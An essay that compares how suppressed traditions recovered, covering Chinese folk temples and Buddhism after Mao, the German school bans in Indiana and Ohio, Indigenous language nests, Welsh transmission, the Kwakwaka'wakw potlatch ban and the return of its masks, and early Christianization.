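After 1949 the new government stopped Daoist ordinations and banned the married priests who lived at home and performed rites for villagers. Almost all of these priests lost their ritual manuscripts during the Cultural Revolution, as Lai Chi-Tim reports in *Daoism in China Today, 1980–2002*. Villagers sometimes tore down their own temples, including one to the Black Dragon King, a rain god, in a valley of northern Shaanxi.

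National counts of the damage cover only the recognized religions. *The Religious Revival in China* (Hongyi Lai, 2003) gives 120,000 places of worship for the early years of Communist rule and 40,000 for the late 1980s, several years after temples and churches began reopening.

Some temples, statues and families of priests survived the suppression. Many villages had turned their temples into schools or barns, which kept the walls standing, and some families hid statues of gods at home. Near Shenzhen, in the south, Lai Chi-Tim met a family named Chen that had produced Daoist priests for at least four generations. The father had to stop performing rites in the 1950s, but his four sons now perform them.

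The ban was also much shorter than the Soviet one. Thirty years, about one generation, passed between the Communist victory and the change of policy in 1979. Families can pass on far more of a tradition over one generation than over three, and people who had run temples as adults were still alive when the ban ended.

### How the Black Dragon King won official tolerance

Shaanxi villagers rebuilt the Black Dragon King's temple from scratch in 1982. The anthropologist Adam Chau studied it for his doctorate during 18 months of fieldwork between 1995 and 1998, according to Le Mentec's *Adam Yuet Chau, Miraculous Response*, a review of his later book. *The Politics of Legitimation and the Revival of Popular Religion in Shaanbei* (Chau, 2005) traces how an illegal village shrine became a respectable institution.

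In the mid-1980s, stories spread that the god answered prayers, and the temple began to stage the longest and most expensive opera performances in the region. By the 1990s, worshippers were donating more than a million yuan a year. The temple's leader, whom Chau calls Lao Wang, headed an association of local men who managed the money and the festivals. The temple complex grew to include a primary school and an arboretum with hundreds of species of trees and other plants.

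Temples won official approval through favours and registration. Temple associations treated local officials as guests of honour at festivals and banquets. The police received money, food, cigarettes and liquor for keeping order, and tax officials collected fees from the traders. The electricity bureau also expected gifts, and without them the power might fail during an opera. Temples applied to the religious affairs bureau to register as Daoist or Buddhist sites, which gave them some protection if Beijing ordered another campaign against superstition. The Black Dragon King's temple became an officially recognized Daoist shrine and held a ceremony to hang the plaque.

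Officials had little reason to oppose temples. Their superiors threatened to dismiss them for poor results in birth control, so they imposed heavy fines and raided homes, but nobody reprimanded them for tolerating temples. One county official could not remember religion or superstition being discussed at any government meeting since the reforms began. Some officials were believers themselves, and some village Party secretaries ran temples, a few to atone for what they had done to the gods under Mao. In 1999 the province named a religious affairs official a model worker for registering temples.

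Other anthropologists have described the rebuilding of temples as community resistance to the state. Chau accepts that temples can serve this purpose but thinks the contrast between community and state is too simple, because local officials and temple leaders both gained from the arrangement. However, his main example, in Yulin prefecture, was the richest temple in the region outside government management, and most of the others could only cover their costs. Ordinary temples had less to offer officials, but also less that officials might want to take. By the mid-1990s the prefecture had well over 10,000 temples, so small ones evidently got by too.

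### Money and ritual knowledge in Fujian

Fujian, on the south-eastern coast, had the earliest and fastest revival. The historian of religion Kenneth Dean worked there for over a decade and surveyed 600 villages on the plain around the city of Putian. According to his *Local Communal Religion in Contemporary South-east China*, villagers rebuilt many temples in the early 1980s and had restored their festivals by the middle of the decade. By the end of the decade, processions again linked whole networks of villages, and activity levelled off in the mid-1990s.

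Relearning the rituals took longer than rebuilding the temples. Daoist priests rebuilt their collections of liturgical texts by borrowing from one another and copying, though most lamented that much of the tradition was lost. They began with simplified rituals, and villages then asked for longer and more elaborate ones. The two main Daoist orders had last held ordinations in 1946 and 1947. When one of them resumed ordinations in Beijing in 1989, it shortened the ceremony from the traditional hundred days to twenty and admitted 75 people aged 21 to 75.

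Emigrants from Fujian had also taken their gods to Southeast Asia and Taiwan, where they went on worshipping them beyond the reach of the Chinese state. *Ritual revolutions* (Dean 2015) connects the revival to money, labour and ritual knowledge moving through these overseas temple networks. In 1989, people in Xijiang village told a Los Angeles Times reporter (*Revival in China*) that an Indonesian Chinese man, Li Xiexie, had given most of the money for their temple to a healing god. He had also helped to pay for a school and a clinic. Officials had a reason to welcome such donors because they might go on to invest in roads, hospitals or factories.

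Foreign money probably did more to speed up the revival than to cause it. In Dongzhai, another Fujian village, a man helping to run a festival said the peasants had rebuilt their temple without outside help. People in northern Shaanxi, which sent few emigrants overseas, also rebuilt thousands of temples.

Retired Party members joined many temple committees in Fujian and helped them take control of their temples from officials. Some committees paved roads, brought in electricity and funded scholarships, and Dean describes the temple networks as an unofficial second tier of local government. Dean and Zheng's later, larger survey, *Ritual Alliances of the Putian Plain* (2010), counted 724 villages in 153 alliances that hold processions together.

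Several parts of religious life did not return. The government kept its ban on the summer festivals for feeding hungry ghosts, which had balanced the New Year rites. Lineages (groups of families with a common ancestor) rebuilt some of their halls but never recovered the land that had paid for their ceremonies. Most cities lost their neighbourhood temples for good, and children there grow up with little or no contact with village ritual. Elsewhere in the south-east, many villages had too few people to stage a festival because so many had left to work in the cities.

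Toleration also had limits. In 1988 more than a thousand villagers carrying a goddess through a county town in Fujian fought with police who tried to stop them. In December 2000 the authorities around Wenzhou, a coastal city in neighbouring Zhejiang, demolished 1,200 temples and churches, some with dynamite, saying the buildings had not been properly registered.

### How many temples?

Nobody has counted China's folk temples. The available figures differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they cover different things.

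| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered sites, 2009 | about 130,000 | the five recognized religions |
| Registered sites, 2018 | 144,000 | the five recognized religions |
| Survey of neighbourhood committees, 2014 | up to about 280,000 | traditional temples, shrines and ancestral halls |
| Dean's estimate | 1–2 million | rebuilt or restored village temples |

Fan and Chen quote Dean as assuming two or three temples in each of 680,000 administrative villages, which gives his estimate of 1.4 to 2 million temples. The assumption fits Putian, where he found 1,639 temples in about 600 villages, or 2.7 per village, with at least one in every village. But Putian has one of the densest temple networks in the country.

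The 2014 survey, which Pew Research Center uses, suggests there are fewer than two million temples. Only 35 per cent of committees, the lowest level of local administration, reported a traditional temple, shrine or ancestral hall in their area. If each of those areas had 2.7 temples, the average for a village in Putian, the total across China's 680,000 committees would be about 640,000. The true number may be higher, because committees may have left out sites without official approval, but it could reach two million only if nearly every village in China had as many temples as those in coastal Fujian.

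The counts of registered temples also have problems. Pew Research Center's *Religious change in China* reports that registered Buddhist temples rose from 20,000 to 33,500 between 2009 and 2018, and Daoist ones from 3,000 to 9,000. That is 19,500 more sites, but the total for all religions rose by only 14,000, even though the numbers of churches and mosques hardly changed. The 2018 figures also match those an official gave in 2012, so either growth stopped in 2012 or nobody updated the numbers. Some of the new sites may be old temples that had only recently registered. In the 1990s, Hubei province had 682 registered Buddhist and Daoist temples and 2,067 unregistered ones.

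### Few adherents, many worshippers

Surveys compiled by Pew show that far more people in China practise folk religion than identify with it, the opposite of the pattern for religion in Russia.

| Measure | Share of adults | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Identify with folk religion | 3% | 2018 |
| Identify with any religion | 10% | 2018 |
| Visited a family grave in the past year | 75% | 2018 |
| Care about choosing an auspicious day for special occasions | 62% | 2018 |
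| Believe in feng shui | 47% | 2018 |
| Burn incense to Buddha or other deities at least a few times a year | 26% | 2016 |
| Went to a temple or similar place to pray for good fortune in the past year | 24% | 2018 |
| Believe in Daoist immortals | 18% | 2018 |

Much of the gap between religious practice and reported affiliation comes from the word for religion. Around 1900, Chinese scholars adopted *zongjiao* for organized faiths with clergy and institutions, and *mixin* (superstition) for the rest. A woman who burns incense to the god of wealth can truthfully say that she has no *zongjiao*. Others call everything they do Buddhism. Worshippers also have no congregation to join and are not traditionally expected to pray regularly. They go to whichever god has a reputation for answering requests.

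Some of the gap may be due to concealment, because the government discourages superstition and Party members are supposed to be atheists. But concealment alone would lower the figures for incense and prayer as well as those for identity.

The high figures can be misleading too, because they may include people who are not religious. The question about grave visits did not ask what people did there. Ethnographers report that most burn incense and paper money for the dead, but some only sweep the grave. Some people regard feng shui as science. In a Hakka village that the anthropologist Ellen Oxfeld studied, some people performing funeral rites believed they were guiding a spirit to another world, while others denied that spirits exist.

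In a 2007 survey designed by the sociologist Fenggang Yang, many respondents who claimed no religion either practised without believing or believed without practising. Madsen (2011), in *Religious Renaissance in China Today*, reports that about 58 per cent of respondents claimed no religion and no belief in gods, ghosts or the like. Of this group, 44 per cent had done something religious in the past year, such as burning incense or wearing a charm, and 49 per cent held some supernatural belief. Only 15 per cent of the whole population, or about a quarter of the group, had neither practised nor believed. The other three-quarters had done at least one, so only about 19 per cent of the group can have done both (44 + 49 − 74).

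Surveys show little evidence of a continuing religious boom. The share of people identifying with a religion was 12 per cent in 2010 and 10 per cent in 2018, a difference within the margin of error. The share attending formal religious activities at least a few times a year fell from 11 per cent in 2012 to 6 per cent in 2018. No survey measured folk practice consistently over the period. Adults under 35 were more likely than those over 55 to have gone somewhere to pray for good fortune (29 per cent against 17), but less likely to burn incense.

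### Yang's three markets

Yang adapted the supply-side theory to a country where the state licenses some religions and bans others. In 2006 he divided Chinese religion into three markets. The red market consists of legal organizations and their registered sites. The black market consists of banned groups, such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement outlawed in 1999. The gray market consists of everything whose legal status is unclear, including most folk religion. Yang argued that when the state limits the red market and punishes the black one, believers move into the gray market, and that the gray market grows as regulation becomes more restrictive.

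Yang later added an idea from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who described communist countries as shortage economies, where shoppers who cannot find what they want queue, search, put off buying or accept a substitute. Yang proposed that Chinese believers do the same when the state allows too few temples and churches. Unlike Stark and his colleagues, he also held that demand for religion can grow.

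The term "gray market" describes folk religion well. The Black Dragon King's temple operated for years before it registered, and Hubei had three unregistered temples for every registered one.

Yang's prediction about regulation is less convincing. Regulation was harshest during the Cultural Revolution, when open folk worship almost disappeared, and the gray market expanded only after enforcement relaxed. The rules changed much less than their enforcement, since folk religion stayed illegal after 1982. A large gray market seems to need strict laws that officials do not enforce. Yang could reply that worship moved into the home under Mao, where nobody counted it, but that would make the size of the market very hard to measure and the prediction hard to test.

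The idea of shortage explains the rush to rebuild after 1979, when people had waited years to honour their gods and their dead. It fits village religion less well, because villagers build the temple, choose its committee and hire the priests, which makes them suppliers as well as customers. In south-eastern China every household is expected to contribute to the communal festivals, which leaves little room for consumer choice. Many villagers also wanted folk gods in the first place, not as a substitute for something the state had made scarce.

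Competition is mostly among people who sell services. An abstract in the bibliography *Popular Religion* objects to the market model on the grounds that Buddhist monks, Daoist priests and other specialists compete for funerals and festivals, while membership churches competing for believers are much less typical. The model fits a healing medium with a growing reputation much better than it fits a village temple.

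### Buddhism

Buddhism is legal and has a national association, so most of its monasteries belong to the red market. *The Buddhist Revival Movement* (Liu and DiSalvatore, 2022), a student paper that relays other scholars' figures, reports that there were 40,000 monasteries in 1949 and almost none during the Cultural Revolution. About 500,000 monks and nuns had to return to lay life. By 2006 there were 15,000 monasteries and 100,000 clergy.

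The official figure of 222,000 Buddhist clergy in 2018 seems to include Tibetan monks and nuns, who made up most of the Buddhist clergy in 2003, so it probably overstates the recovery among the Han, China's ethnic majority. The Han monastic population has probably recovered to only a fraction of its former size. Recruitment is difficult because the state bans religious education for children and requires nine years of schooling, and city life offers young people more than it used to.

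The state also controls how monks are trained. It oversees the teaching and textbooks at Buddhist colleges, which prepare future monastery leaders and numbered 19 in 2003. An abbot who needs permission to build and recognition from the official association has good reason to avoid conflict with the state. Buddhism therefore recovered its buildings and a trained clergy before folk religion could gain legal status, but with less independence.

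Lay Buddhists are harder to count than monks. In Hubei, officials recorded 93,000 Buddhists in 1982 and 800,000 in 1996, an increase that births cannot explain. Many of the additional Buddhists must have been adults who took up Buddhism or became willing to admit to it, and some may be worshippers of folk gods who had previously been left out of the count. Hongyi Lai found that Han Buddhists and Daoists mostly sought help in this life rather than rewards in the next. Yang's survey put self-identified Buddhists at 18 per cent of adults, more than the 12 per cent that a different survey found for all religions together in 2010, so the wording of survey questions matters here as well. Laypeople also met outside the monasteries. In the 1980s a policeman in Sichuan complained to the *People's Daily* that an itinerant teacher, with the help of local leaders, had set up Buddhist idols in a government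 courtyard and was enrolling disciples there.

Temples also became businesses. By 2012 nearly half of China's top-rated tourist sites were religious, most of them Buddhist or Daoist. Local governments had encouraged temple building to attract visitors, and developers put up temples and giant statues for profit. From 2012 the central government tried to stop this, and in 2017 it banned commercial temple building. Commerce did not replace sincere worship, though. At one famous Buddhist temple, fewer than one visitor in six said they had come only to see the sights.

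In the best-known case of monastic commerce, Shi Yongxin, the abbot of the Shaolin Temple, turned the temple's fame for martial arts into an international brand. In July 2025 the temple announced that he was under criminal investigation for embezzling its funds, and the Buddhist Association cancelled his ordination certificate.

### Tighter control since 2018

Revised Regulations on Religious Affairs took effect in February 2018, and the following month the Party's United Front Work Department took direct charge of the government's religious affairs agency. The regulations ban large outdoor religious statues outside temple and church grounds. They require official approval for foreign donations of more than 100,000 yuan, a rule that would have applied to many of the gifts that rebuilt temples in Fujian. Rules from September 2023 require registered sites to support the Party's leadership.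 In September 2025 the government barred clergy from preaching through livestreams, chat groups or short videos except on licensed religious platforms.

The bigger change for folk temples was that governments began to decide which ones could exist. A 2015 national document directed local authorities to regulate folk religion, and the provinces set their own conditions. Guangdong registers a folk temple only if its buildings cover at least 500 square metres, so a small village shrine there cannot register even if its committee cooperates. Hunan requires only 50 square metres.

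The clearest figures are from Zhejiang, which listed 35,000 folk religious sites in 2013 and 17,000 in 2020, after officials had closed, demolished or converted those that failed to qualify. In early 2019 officials in Gaoyou, a city in neighbouring Jiangsu, removed thousands of small shrines to the earth god. No national count of such demolitions exists, so it is uncertain how typical these places are. Much of the reporting comes from activists and exile media, which have good access to angry villagers but little reason to cover temples that officials left alone.

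Chau's account of Shaanxi helps explain how toleration could end so quickly. Local officials protected temples because they gained from them and because their superiors did not object. Once those superiors began to inspect temples, as they had once inspected birth control, the same officials had reason to close them, and temples that had relied on their support had little other protection.

The effect of state pressure on private worship is unknown. In a 2021 survey, only 7 per cent of adults named a religion and 3 per cent attended religious activities, but the survey covered 19 provinces instead of 28, and the pandemic had closed many temples. Folk practice at home and at family graves needs no registered site, and the measures of it that Pew reports date from 2018 or earlier. Han villagers face far less pressure than Uyghur Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists.

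## Recovering banned languages and Indigenous ceremonies

Daoist priests in Fujian recovered part of their rituals by copying one another's manuscripts. Spoken languages are much harder to recover from written records. Children learn to speak by hearing fluent people for thousands of hours, and adults need years of practice to become fluent. A government can therefore end a language by keeping children away from its speakers, without changing what anyone believes.

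### Boarding schools

The United States and Canada suppressed the languages and ceremonies of many of their Indigenous peoples. In 1879 an army officer, Richard Henry Pratt, opened a boarding school in an old barracks at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, more than a thousand miles from the Plains families whose children he recruited. Staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. In an investigation completed in 2024, the US Interior Department identified 417 such federal schools and at least 973 children who died in them. In Canada, about 150,000 children went to residential schools, which churches ran for the government. The last one closed in the 1990s.

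Soviet children whose churches were closed could still learn from their grandmothers at home. Boarding schools took Indigenous children away from everyone who could have taught them, as China's boarding schools do to Tibetan children today. In the earlier example of families teaching without outside help, a 60 per cent success rate in each generation left 22 per cent of the third generation in the tradition. If a third of each generation boards and only 10 per cent of those children keep the language, the average success rate falls to 43 per cent, and 8 per cent of the third generation remains in the tradition.

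Many former pupils later spoke only English to their own children, to spare them the same punishments. Using Canadian survey data, the economist Donna Feir found that, on average, the schools achieved the cultural assimilation the government wanted. But the schools were not the only cause of language loss. Jobs and, later, television also encouraged people to use English, and many languages have declined even though their speakers' children never went to boarding school.

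### The ban on German in Indiana and Ohio

When day schools ban a language, parents can still teach it in the evenings and on weekends. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka studied how German Americans used that time.

Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States before the First World War. Many of their children learned partly in German, in church schools or in the public schools of cities such as Cincinnati. After America entered the war in 1917, German became suspect, and Iowa's governor declared that people should speak only English on trains and over the telephone. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. In 1919, Indiana and Ohio banned German by name in both public and church schools. The Supreme Court overturned such restrictions on private schools in 1923.

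Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, began with 30,987 men whose parents were born in Germany and who lived in 1920 along the borders of Indiana and Ohio with Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She found 14,593 of them again in the 1930 or 1940 census by matching names and birth years. Some had been of school age under the bans, and others had already left school. Her estimate of the effect was:

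(younger men − older men, in Indiana and Ohio) − (younger men − older men, in Michigan and Kentucky)

Subtracting the second difference removes any change that affected German Americans in all four states, such as gradual assimilation.

| Outcome in adult life | Estimated effect of the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marrying someone of German descent | 6–9 points more likely | the younger men were only 18 to 27 when the census recorded their wives |
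| Children's first names | more German, like a change from Ted to Adelbert | names measure identity only indirectly |
| Volunteering for the US Army, 1940–42 | 7–9 points less likely, when the average for younger men was 13% | few men in the sample, and army serial numbers identify volunteers imperfectly |

Fouka tested whether chance could explain these results by reassigning the bans at random 10,000 times and counting how often an effect as large appeared. The findings on names and volunteering held up, but the one on marriage did not. Her later summary in CEPREMAP's *La Fabrique d'une nation* (2024) also gives a smaller increase for marriage, 4 to 6 points, and Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* reports only about 1 point.

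Fouka attributes this to parents teaching more German culture at home once the schools stopped. Between 1916 and 1921 the Missouri Synod, a large Lutheran church with many German members, gained more Sunday school pupils in Indiana and Ohio than in the neighbouring states. The effect on names was stronger in counties with more Lutherans and in counties with fewer Germans, where Bisin and Verdier's model predicts that parents will try hardest to pass on their culture. The effect disappeared among men with only one German parent, but they, too, volunteered less often, which is harder to explain by their parents' devotion to German culture.

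Strict language policies do not always provoke a backlash. According to Warren, Lleras-Muney and Shertzer found that English-only laws had little effect on immigrant children's English, schooling or army service. Fouka (2023) argues in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* that assimilation is more likely to succeed when its goals are within reach, the rewards are high and the authorities strictly enforce the rules.

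The backlash against the bans did not restore German in American schools. Most church schools never resumed teaching in German after 1923, and the number of high school students learning it never recovered. Parents can easily give a child a German name and send them to Sunday school for an hour a week, but neither makes the child fluent. A ban can therefore strengthen a minority's identity while its language continues to disappear.

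### The age of the youngest speakers

Once parents stop speaking a language to their children, its remaining fluent speakers age and no younger ones replace them. Suppose the last children to learn a language at home were born in 1940, and adults can look after toddlers all day until they are 70. In 1980, speakers born between 1910 and 1940 are young enough to run a nursery. By 2000, only those born in the 1930s are, and after 2010 nobody is, although the last speaker may live until 2035. The deadline for starting a nursery is therefore about 25 years before the last speaker dies.

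In the 1970s, surveys in New Zealand found that most fluent speakers of Māori were middle-aged or older. Māori elders and officials responded in 1982 by starting the kōhanga reo, or "language nest", a nursery where older speakers talk to small children only in Māori. The nests bypassed the parents, many of whom had grown up with English. By 1993 there were more than 800. Hawaiians adopted the idea in 1984. Hawaii's government had made English the language of schools in 1896, and by the early 1980s probably fewer than 50 children outside the isolated island of Niʻihau spoke Hawaiian.

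Communities that start later can pair the remaining elders with adult learners, who then teach the children, and can also use recordings and books. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had lost their last fluent speakers more than a century before the linguist Jessie Little Doe Baird began to reconstruct their language in the 1990s. She worked from related languages and from old letters, deeds and a seventeenth-century Bible, a written record that very few lost languages can match. She raised a daughter to speak the language.

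### Six recoveries compared

The figures below come from censuses and surveys that ask different questions, so they are better for tracking one language over time than for ranking the six languages.

| Language | Main method | People who can speak it | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | schools that teach in Welsh, and Welsh lessons in the others | 538,300 in 2021, down from 582,400 in 2001 | about half of speakers use it daily |
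| Basque | schools that teach in Basque | about 31% of people over 15 in 2021 | about 13% of people heard talking in the street |
| Māori | immersion nurseries and schools | about 214,000 in 2023, up 15% in five years | the main language in few homes |
| Hawaiian | immersion nurseries and schools | roughly 20,000 | a few hundred native speakers from Niʻihau, and some newly Hawaiian-speaking families |
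| Breton | a small network of immersion and bilingual schools | about 107,000 in 2024, half the 2018 figure | mostly among older people |
| Hebrew | schools and homes, in a population without a shared language | first language of about half of Israeli adults | the main language of the country |

Franco kept Basque out of public life, and Basque parents set up clandestine schools under his rule. After his death, the Basque government in Spain made Basque-medium teaching widely available. Across the whole Basque region in Spain and France, 31 per cent of people can speak Basque, but only 13 per cent are heard speaking it. People usually hold a conversation in Basque only if everyone in it knows the language, which could explain the gap even if speakers are not reluctant to use it. If people met at random, both members of a pair would know Basque about 9 per cent of the time, and all three members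 of a trio about 3 per cent. The observed 13 per cent is higher than either figure, so Basque speakers evidently seek one another out.

Schools that restore a language do not always change how people see themselves. CEPREMAP's book describes how Catalonia and the Spanish Basque Country both introduced bilingual schooling in 1983. Catalan lessons were compulsory, and people who had attended the new schools were more likely to say they felt only Catalan (25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of others). Basque parents could choose the language of instruction, and researchers found no effect on identity.

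Breton has recovered least. French teachers shamed and beat children for speaking local languages, but Fouka attributes much of the spread of French to the roads, railways and jobs that made it useful. Most Breton-speaking parents switched to French with their children in the decades after the Second World War. Parents founded the first Diwan immersion schools in 1977, but only about 20,000 pupils now learn in Breton, mostly in bilingual classes. Even if all of them became fluent, they would replace less than a fifth of the speakers Breton lost in the six years to 2024, according to the surveys. In 2021 the Constitutional Council ruled that immersion teaching was incompatible with the constitution, which makes French the language of the republic.

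Hebrew is an apparent exception to the deadline, since it was revived after well over a thousand years without native speakers. Jews had never stopped praying, studying and writing in it, so many adult men could already read it. From the 1880s, Jewish migrants to Palestine arrived speaking Yiddish, Arabic, Ladino and other languages, and needed a common one. The journalist Eliezer Ben-Yehuda raised his son, born in 1882, to speak only Hebrew, and schools began to teach in it. By the end of the First World War, about 40 per cent of Palestine's Jews gave Hebrew as their main language. The Welsh, Bretons and Māori already share English or French with their neighbours, so they don't need their own languages to communicate the way those migrants needed Hebrew.

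### Speaking Welsh at school and at home

Wales has the most detailed figures on how a language passes from parents to children. The latest survey, for the year to March 2026, suggests that 843,700 people can speak Welsh, far more than the census found. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* warns against comparing the two. The survey is voluntary, its sample has shrunk, and people seem more willing to say they speak Welsh by telephone than in person. The survey estimates that 446,800 people speak Welsh daily, or 53 per cent of those who say they can speak it.

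School matters most for Welsh speakers with no fluent parent. According to the Welsh Government, 31 per cent of them began to learn the language in nursery school and 34 per cent in primary school, while 84 per cent of speakers with at least one fluent parent began at home.

The Welsh Government reports that in the 2021 census, 80.7 per cent of children aged three and four who lived with a Welsh-speaking couple spoke Welsh themselves, almost the same as in 2011. Where only one partner spoke Welsh, the share was 45 per cent if that partner was a woman and 34 per cent if a man (Welsh Government, *Welsh language household transmission rates, by sex (Census 2021)*).

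Marriage to non-speakers reduces the number of young speakers by less than these rates suggest. Suppose 100 Welsh speakers, half of them women, all marry, and every couple has two children. If they marry one another, the 50 couples have 100 children, of whom 81 speak Welsh. If they all marry non-speakers, the 100 couples have 200 children, of whom 79 speak it. In both cases the next generation has about a fifth fewer speakers, and schools have to make up the difference.

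Schools teach Welsh to each new generation of children, but their pupils may not pass it on at home. In interviews reported by the Welsh Government (2020), people who had learned Welsh at home wanted to speak it with their own children. Those who had learned it in Welsh-medium schools had generally not considered doing so, though they did want their children to attend such schools. Researchers call this "donation" as opposed to transmission. A language that depends on donation needs a government willing to pay for its schools in every generation, so it is more vulnerable to a change of policy than one that families speak at home.

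The census also shows that the share of three- and four-year-olds who could speak Welsh fell from 23.3 per cent in 2011 to 18.2 per cent in 2021. Some of that fall may be a reporting error, because parents answer for their children. *In the Blood or in the Water?* compared parents' census answers with what the same young people later said when they entered university, and found that parents often misjudged their children's Welsh. The 2021 census also came after a year of closed schools and nurseries, when parents may have heard less Welsh from their children than usual.

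### The potlatch ban

The Kwakwaka'wakw, a group of First Nations on northern Vancouver Island and the nearby coast, hold potlatches to mark births, marriages, deaths, the giving of names and the installing of chiefs. U'mista Cultural Centre's *The History of the Potlatch Collection* explains that the hosts dance their family's history with songs and masks, and pay guests with gifts to act as witnesses. The Kwakwaka'wakw had no written language at the time, so the guests' memories were the record, according to a speaker quoted in Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Bringing the potlatch home*. Banning the potlatch therefore also threatened a family's ability to prove its claim to a name or rank.

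Missionaries and officials considered the potlatch wasteful and immoral. In April 1884 Canada's Parliament made it an offence to take part in one or encourage one, punishable by two to six months in jail, and the law took effect the next year. Officials barely enforced it at first because the wording was too vague to stand up in court. Parliament tightened the law in 1895, and in 1918 it allowed Indian agents, the government's local administrators, to try cases themselves.

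A potlatch was hard to hide because it needed many guests, and a name given without witnesses carried little weight. According to the NZ Herald, people gathered on remote islands and in bad weather when the agents could not travel. Others gave out the gifts months after the dances or passed them off as Christmas presents.

On Christmas Day 1921, Dan Cranmer held a large potlatch at Village Island, where his wife's relatives lived, far from the agent, William Halliday. Halliday heard of it, and he and a police sergeant charged 45 people with offences such as making speeches, dancing, and carrying or receiving gifts. Twenty men and women went to Oakalla prison near Vancouver for two or three months. Another 22 received suspended sentences under an agreement that their whole tribes would give up their potlatch regalia. U'mista Cultural Centre calls this agreement illegal. Some chiefs also signed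 a promise not to potlatch until the law changed, according to the centre's *The Meaning of U'mista*.

The government took more than 400 pieces, according to a University of Toronto thesis, *The Kwakwaka'wakw Potlatch Collection and its Many Social Contexts*. Halliday displayed the masks in the parish hall at Alert Bay, the main Kwakwaka'wakw settlement, and charged admission. His department reprimanded him for selling 33 pieces to George Heye, a New York collector. Most of the rest went to museums in Ottawa and Toronto, but Duncan Campbell Scott, the department's senior official, kept some for his private collection.

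Potlatches then continued in secret for years. The ban ended in 1951, when Parliament left it out of the revised Indian Act without announcing the change. The carver Mungo Martin hosted the first legal public potlatch in Victoria. The U'mista Cultural Centre dates it to 1952, while other accounts give 1953.

### Getting the masks back

Canada dropped the potlatch ban from the Indian Act in 1951, but this did not return the confiscated regalia. Chief Jimmy Sewid and others began pressing for its return in the late 1950s and the 1960s. The national museum in Ottawa agreed to give up its share only if the Kwakwaka'wakw built a museum to house it. Two communities wanted the collection, so each built a museum, one at Cape Mudge in 1979 and the other at Alert Bay in 1980. The oldest living descendants of the original owners decided which museum should receive each piece.

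The Alert Bay museum took the name U'mista, a word for the return of people captured by raiders. Its masks stand roughly in the order they would appear at a potlatch. The U'mista Cultural Centre explains that they are not in glass cases because some people felt it was wrong to lock them up again. The Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto returned its part of the collection in 1988. Sixteen more of the pieces in New York came back in 2002, eighty years after the trials. A mask from the British Museum is at Alert Bay on long-term loan, and nobody knows where some of the other objects are.

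### Why the potlatch recovered further than the language

The Kwakwaka'wakw recovered their ceremony, but their language, Kwak'wala, now has fewer than 200 fluent speakers. From 1929 to 1974, many of their children attended St Michael's, a residential school at Alert Bay. A ceremony can survive if a few people know the songs, dances and carving and everyone else learns by attending a few days a year, but a language needs many people to use it with children every day.

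Living elders mattered most to the recovery, as they did in China's villages. The ban ended only thirty years after the Cranmer arrests. Mungo Martin, who was in his seventies when he hosted the first legal potlatch, had learned to carve and sing long before the arrests. He spent his last years training younger relatives, who then taught others.

The masks were less essential, since legal potlatches resumed more than twenty-five years before the first of them came back, and carvers could make new ones. But old objects helped restore lapsed skills. The North Island Gazette reported that local weavers could study the technique of Anisalaga, a Tlingit woman who had brought the craft to the Kwakwaka'wakw, when a museum in Paris returned a blanket she wove in the late nineteenth century.

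Writing and sound recordings played a similar supporting role. From the 1880s George Hunt, who grew up among the Kwakwaka'wakw, worked with the anthropologist Franz Boas to write down thousands of pages of Kwakwaka'wakw stories and ceremonies. The musicologist Ida Halpern began recording chiefs' songs in 1947, while the potlatch was still illegal. The chiefs agreed partly because they feared that no younger singers would learn the songs. Singers can check their memory against a recording, but the right to perform a song still belongs to particular families.

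### The Sun Dance and the law of 1978

Many peoples of the Great Plains hold the Sun Dance in summer. Dancers fast for several days and dance around a central tree, and in some communities they pierce their skin as a sacrifice. The US government made the ceremony an offence in 1883, and Canada's 1895 law banned ceremonies that involved wounding. Some communities kept holding it in remote places or left out the piercing. The US commissioner of Indian affairs lifted the American ban in 1934, but open piercing remained rare until the 1950s and 1960s.

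The American Indian Religious Freedom Act of 1978 committed the United States to protecting Native Americans' right to practise their religions, including access to sacred sites and the use of sacred objects, but it contained no penalties. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed the Forest Service to build a road through an area of northern California where the Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa held ceremonies, and found that the Act gave them no right they could enforce in court. The road was never built, because Congress added the route to a protected wilderness two years later.

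## State-imposed change that lasted: Christianization, the English Reformation and Turkish script

The Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa could challenge the road in court only because they still held ceremonies in the area. Every study of recovery has this selection problem. When a government erases a tradition completely, nobody is left to revive it, so a list of revivals makes state cultural engineering look less effective than it is.

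Suppose governments try to erase 100 traditions. They wipe out 40 completely, and 45 of the 60 that keep some carriers later recover. A researcher who starts from surviving communities will find a recovery rate of 75 per cent (45 of 60), when the true rate is 45 per cent. Campaigns that collapse early leave few records, which causes a smaller error in the other direction. If 20 more traditions survived bans that officials hardly enforced, the true rate would be 54 per cent (65 of 120).

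Manichaeism, a religion that began in third-century Persia, once had followers from North Africa to China. Roman, Persian and Chinese rulers persecuted it, and it has almost completely disappeared. A stone figure of its prophet Mani survives at a temple in Fujian, where local people came to worship him as a Buddha.

### Christianity in the Roman Empire and the north

When the emperor Constantine adopted Christianity in 312, perhaps a tenth of the empire's 60 million people were Christians. He paid for churches, excused clergy from expensive civic duties and let bishops judge lawsuits. Later emperors turned to bans. Constantius II made sacrifice a capital crime in 356, Theodosius I closed the temples to worshippers in 391 and 392, and Justinian barred pagans from teaching around 529, two centuries after Constantine's first patronage.

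Historians still dispute how much of the Roman Empire's conversion to Christianity came from force. Rodney Stark, one of the founders of the supply-side theory, argued in 1996 that Christianity hardly needed the state. He started with 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and assumed growth of 40 per cent a decade, which gives 6.3 million by 300 and 33.9 million, more than half the empire's population, by 350. But the starting number is a guess, and most of the increase comes after emperors had begun paying for churches.

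Ramsay MacMullen put more weight on money, jobs and violence. In the 380s the orator Libanius complained that monks were wrecking temples in the Syrian countryside without legal authority. Peter Brown and others suspect that Christian writers exaggerated both the violence and Christianity's victory. Archaeologists have found signs of deliberate destruction at only a small proportion of temples, and many temples seem to have decayed after city councils stopped paying for their upkeep.

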